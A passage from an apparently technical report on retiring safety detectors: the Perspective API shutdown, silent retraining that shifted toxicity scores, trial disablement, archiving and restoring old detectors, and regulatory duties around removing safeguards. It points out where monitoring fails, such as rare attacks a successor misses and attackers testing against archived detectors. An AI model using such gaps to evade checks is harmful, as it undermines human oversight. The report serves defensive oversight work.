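Other people and programs may rely on a detector in ways its owner doesn't know about. A second detector may take its score as an input, a training team may use it to filter data, and customers may have set their own thresholds for its scores. The retirement notice should state the date, the reason, the nearest substitute and how its scores differ, and how to object. Objections also reveal uses that the inventory missed.

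The closure of Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, shows how much can depend on one shared detector. Jigsaw cites lower demand, changes in AI capabilities and a change in its own mission. It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026, and the service ends on December 31. Existing users therefore had ten months in which they could still score text but could not request more capacity, which can make it difficult to rescore a large archive before the service ends. Jigsaw mentions that other tools exist but does not help users migrate.

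At its peak Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study it:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare others with | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure online discussion | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the subject of a general critique | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 used Perspective for measurement, so their findings depend on its scores. After the shutdown, nobody can recompute those scores or use Perspective to score new text.

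Part of this damage came before the closure. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without a changelog or any way to request an older version. It announced updates only in a group, and said it couldn't announce all of them there. For people who depended on the old version, each update retired it without notice. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts, with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. A developer who compared new scores with old published ones could have reported a large safety improvement that came entirely from the change in the detector.

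Retraining was reasonable, because slurs and coded language change. Replacing the old version under the same name caused the harm, and Jigsaw could have avoided most of it by numbering each version and keeping old ones available for a while.

Hartmann and colleagues, who work outside Jigsaw, have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, with identifiers in place of the texts. Researchers who can still obtain the texts can use these scores to check old results and compare a successor with Perspective on the same items, but they can't use them to score new text. Preserving Perspective itself would require Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines, which Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to do. Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a benchmarking platform, to the non-profit MLCommons.

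Finding a substitute is also harder than Jigsaw's notice suggests. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its standard name points to the latest model, so its users could face the same silent changes. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier offers both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures. Their paper argues for publicly governed tools, so they have a reason to stress these faults. They also acknowledge that Perspective's problems are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

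### Trial disablement

In a trial disablement, the operator puts the old detector into a shadow run. Reviewers read the items that only this detector flags. If they confirm a failure that meets a condition set beforehand, the operator restores the old detector.

A short trial can't show that it is safe to retire a detector that catches rare failures. In the worked example from the previous section, the old detector is the only one to catch about 8 rare failures a year. There is a 51% chance that none of these occurs in a 30-day trial. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the trial would have to last about 135 days. By then, about three failures would have got through on average, costing $10 million each, unless reviewers could stop them in time. For failures that severe, it makes more sense to test the remaining detectors on stored cases and to leave the old detector blocking these failures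 during the trial.

Trials are better at revealing noise, savings and programs that people forgot depend on the detector. To find those programs, the operator has to briefly stop the detector from producing any scores, at a time when people who can respond to failures are at work. A program that needs the scores will probably fail or raise an error. Some programs may treat a missing score as zero and carry on, so the operator should also look for sudden changes in what other detectors flag.

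### Where to keep the old detector

After the trial, the operator can keep the detector running on a small sample of live traffic, keep it offline but ready to run on demand, or keep only its code and files.

| Copy | Cost | How the operator learns that an old threat is back | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a sample of live traffic | A small share of the original | The copy flags it in the sample | Misses nearly all rare failures |
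| Offline, run on demand | Storage and occasional runs | Someone runs the copy on stored traffic | Finds failures only afterwards |
| Only in code | Almost nothing | Another detector or a victim reports it | May no longer run |

A sample works well for attacks that return in large numbers, but poorly for rare ones. Suppose the old detector catches 90% of a certain kind of attack, and attackers send 200 of them a day. A 1% sample would contain about two a day, so the copy would probably flag one on the first day. If attackers sent only 10 a year, the copy would catch one about every 11 years.

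An offline copy can search all the traffic the operator has stored, and the results can arrive overnight because no user is waiting. Anthropic reviewed its contractors' messages this way, though with a newer model, and could do so only because the transcripts still existed. Privacy rules or its own promises may require an operator to delete traffic after a few weeks, which limits how far back it can search.

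A retired detector's code is the easiest part to keep but the least dependable for restoring it. A judge or probe may be useless once the model it depends on is gone. A signature stays usable much longer because it needs only a scanner that reads the same format. For trained detectors, the operator should store the input processing and test cases along with the weights and settings. The operator should also limit access to this archive, since an attacker with a copy could test attacks on the detectors in private.

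The operator can't rely on any of these copies until someone has restored the detector from it. The operator can schedule a drill, perhaps every quarter, in which an engineer starts the retired detector in a test environment, sends it known failures and records how long this took. If the 200 daily attacks resumed and 81% of them could be caught only by the old detector, about 14 of these would get through during a two-hour restoration and about 2,270 during a two-week one.

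Restoring a detector should need less approval than retiring it. An engineer on night duty should be able to switch it back on without anyone else's approval and explain the decision in the morning. If the operator retired the detector because of its false alarms, the engineer can restore it in a mode that sends flags to reviewers but blocks nothing.

### Duties to monitor and duties to justify a removal

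Laws and official guidance cover monitoring a system after release much more fully than removing one of its safeguards. An operator can fully meet a duty to monitor by measuring a steady decline in performance, but a duty to justify removing a detector requires the operator to show that the system is still acceptable without it.

US banks had the most detailed advice on managing models in a 2011 document known as SR 11-7, which asked them to keep information even on recently retired models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also rescinded a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, which dealt with detectors more directly.

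Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* lists monitoring and a model inventory among the core elements of model risk management guidance. It also notes that the new text excludes generative and agentic AI, so the guidance covers a bank's trained fraud classifier but apparently not a language model that judges the same transactions. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

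RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, as stating that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance won't lead to supervisory criticism. However, KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) explains that criticism can still follow when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law. A bank that retired a fraud detector without any analysis might therefore face criticism only after it had suffered losses. The regulators also plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI models, including generative ones.

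The US Food and Drug Administration comes closer to requiring a justification. A manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new application. While a detector is still useful, operators in other fields could similarly agree on what evidence would be enough to retire it, so that nobody sets the standard with a particular saving in mind.

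The EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes between monitoring a system and reassessing it after a change. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to monitor each system throughout its life by collecting and analysing data on its performance. Removing a detector could require a new assessment of the whole system, but only if the provider hadn't planned for the removal in the original assessment and the removal affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Many content filters aren't part of a high-risk system, so these duties won't apply to them.

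The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign it agree to monitor their models after release and to report serious incidents. They also agree to update the risk case they submit to regulators when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined it. Retiring a classifier that the risk case relied on would seem to require an update, although the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

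Anthropic's framework addresses changes to safeguards more directly than most other developers' frameworks do. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and measures that stay "equally or more robust" over time. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep the safeguard as described or track and report noteworthy changes. It also promises to try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

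These promises still allow negative flips on rare attacks, where the new classifier misses an attack the old one caught. Public notice can also be slow, because Risk Reports appear every three to six months and may leave out the 30 days before publication. A change made just after that cutoff could go unreported for about seven months.

| Rule | Duty to monitor | Duty to justify a removal |
|---|---|---|
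| US bank guidance of 2026 | Advised, not enforceable | None that is enforceable |
| FDA change control plans | Depends on the device and its plan | Evidence under the plan, or a new application if safety could be significantly affected |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, for the system's lifetime | New assessment if the removal was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Yes, for developers who sign | Updated risk case if the removal materially undermines it |
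| Anthropic's own policy | Regular reports on safeguards and their effectiveness | Report noteworthy changes and keep protection equally robust |

Most of these duties to justify a removal would not have caught Anthropic's contractor gap, because they begin when someone proposes a change, and nobody had proposed one. Catching it would have required a duty to monitor every route and test that the detectors fire there.
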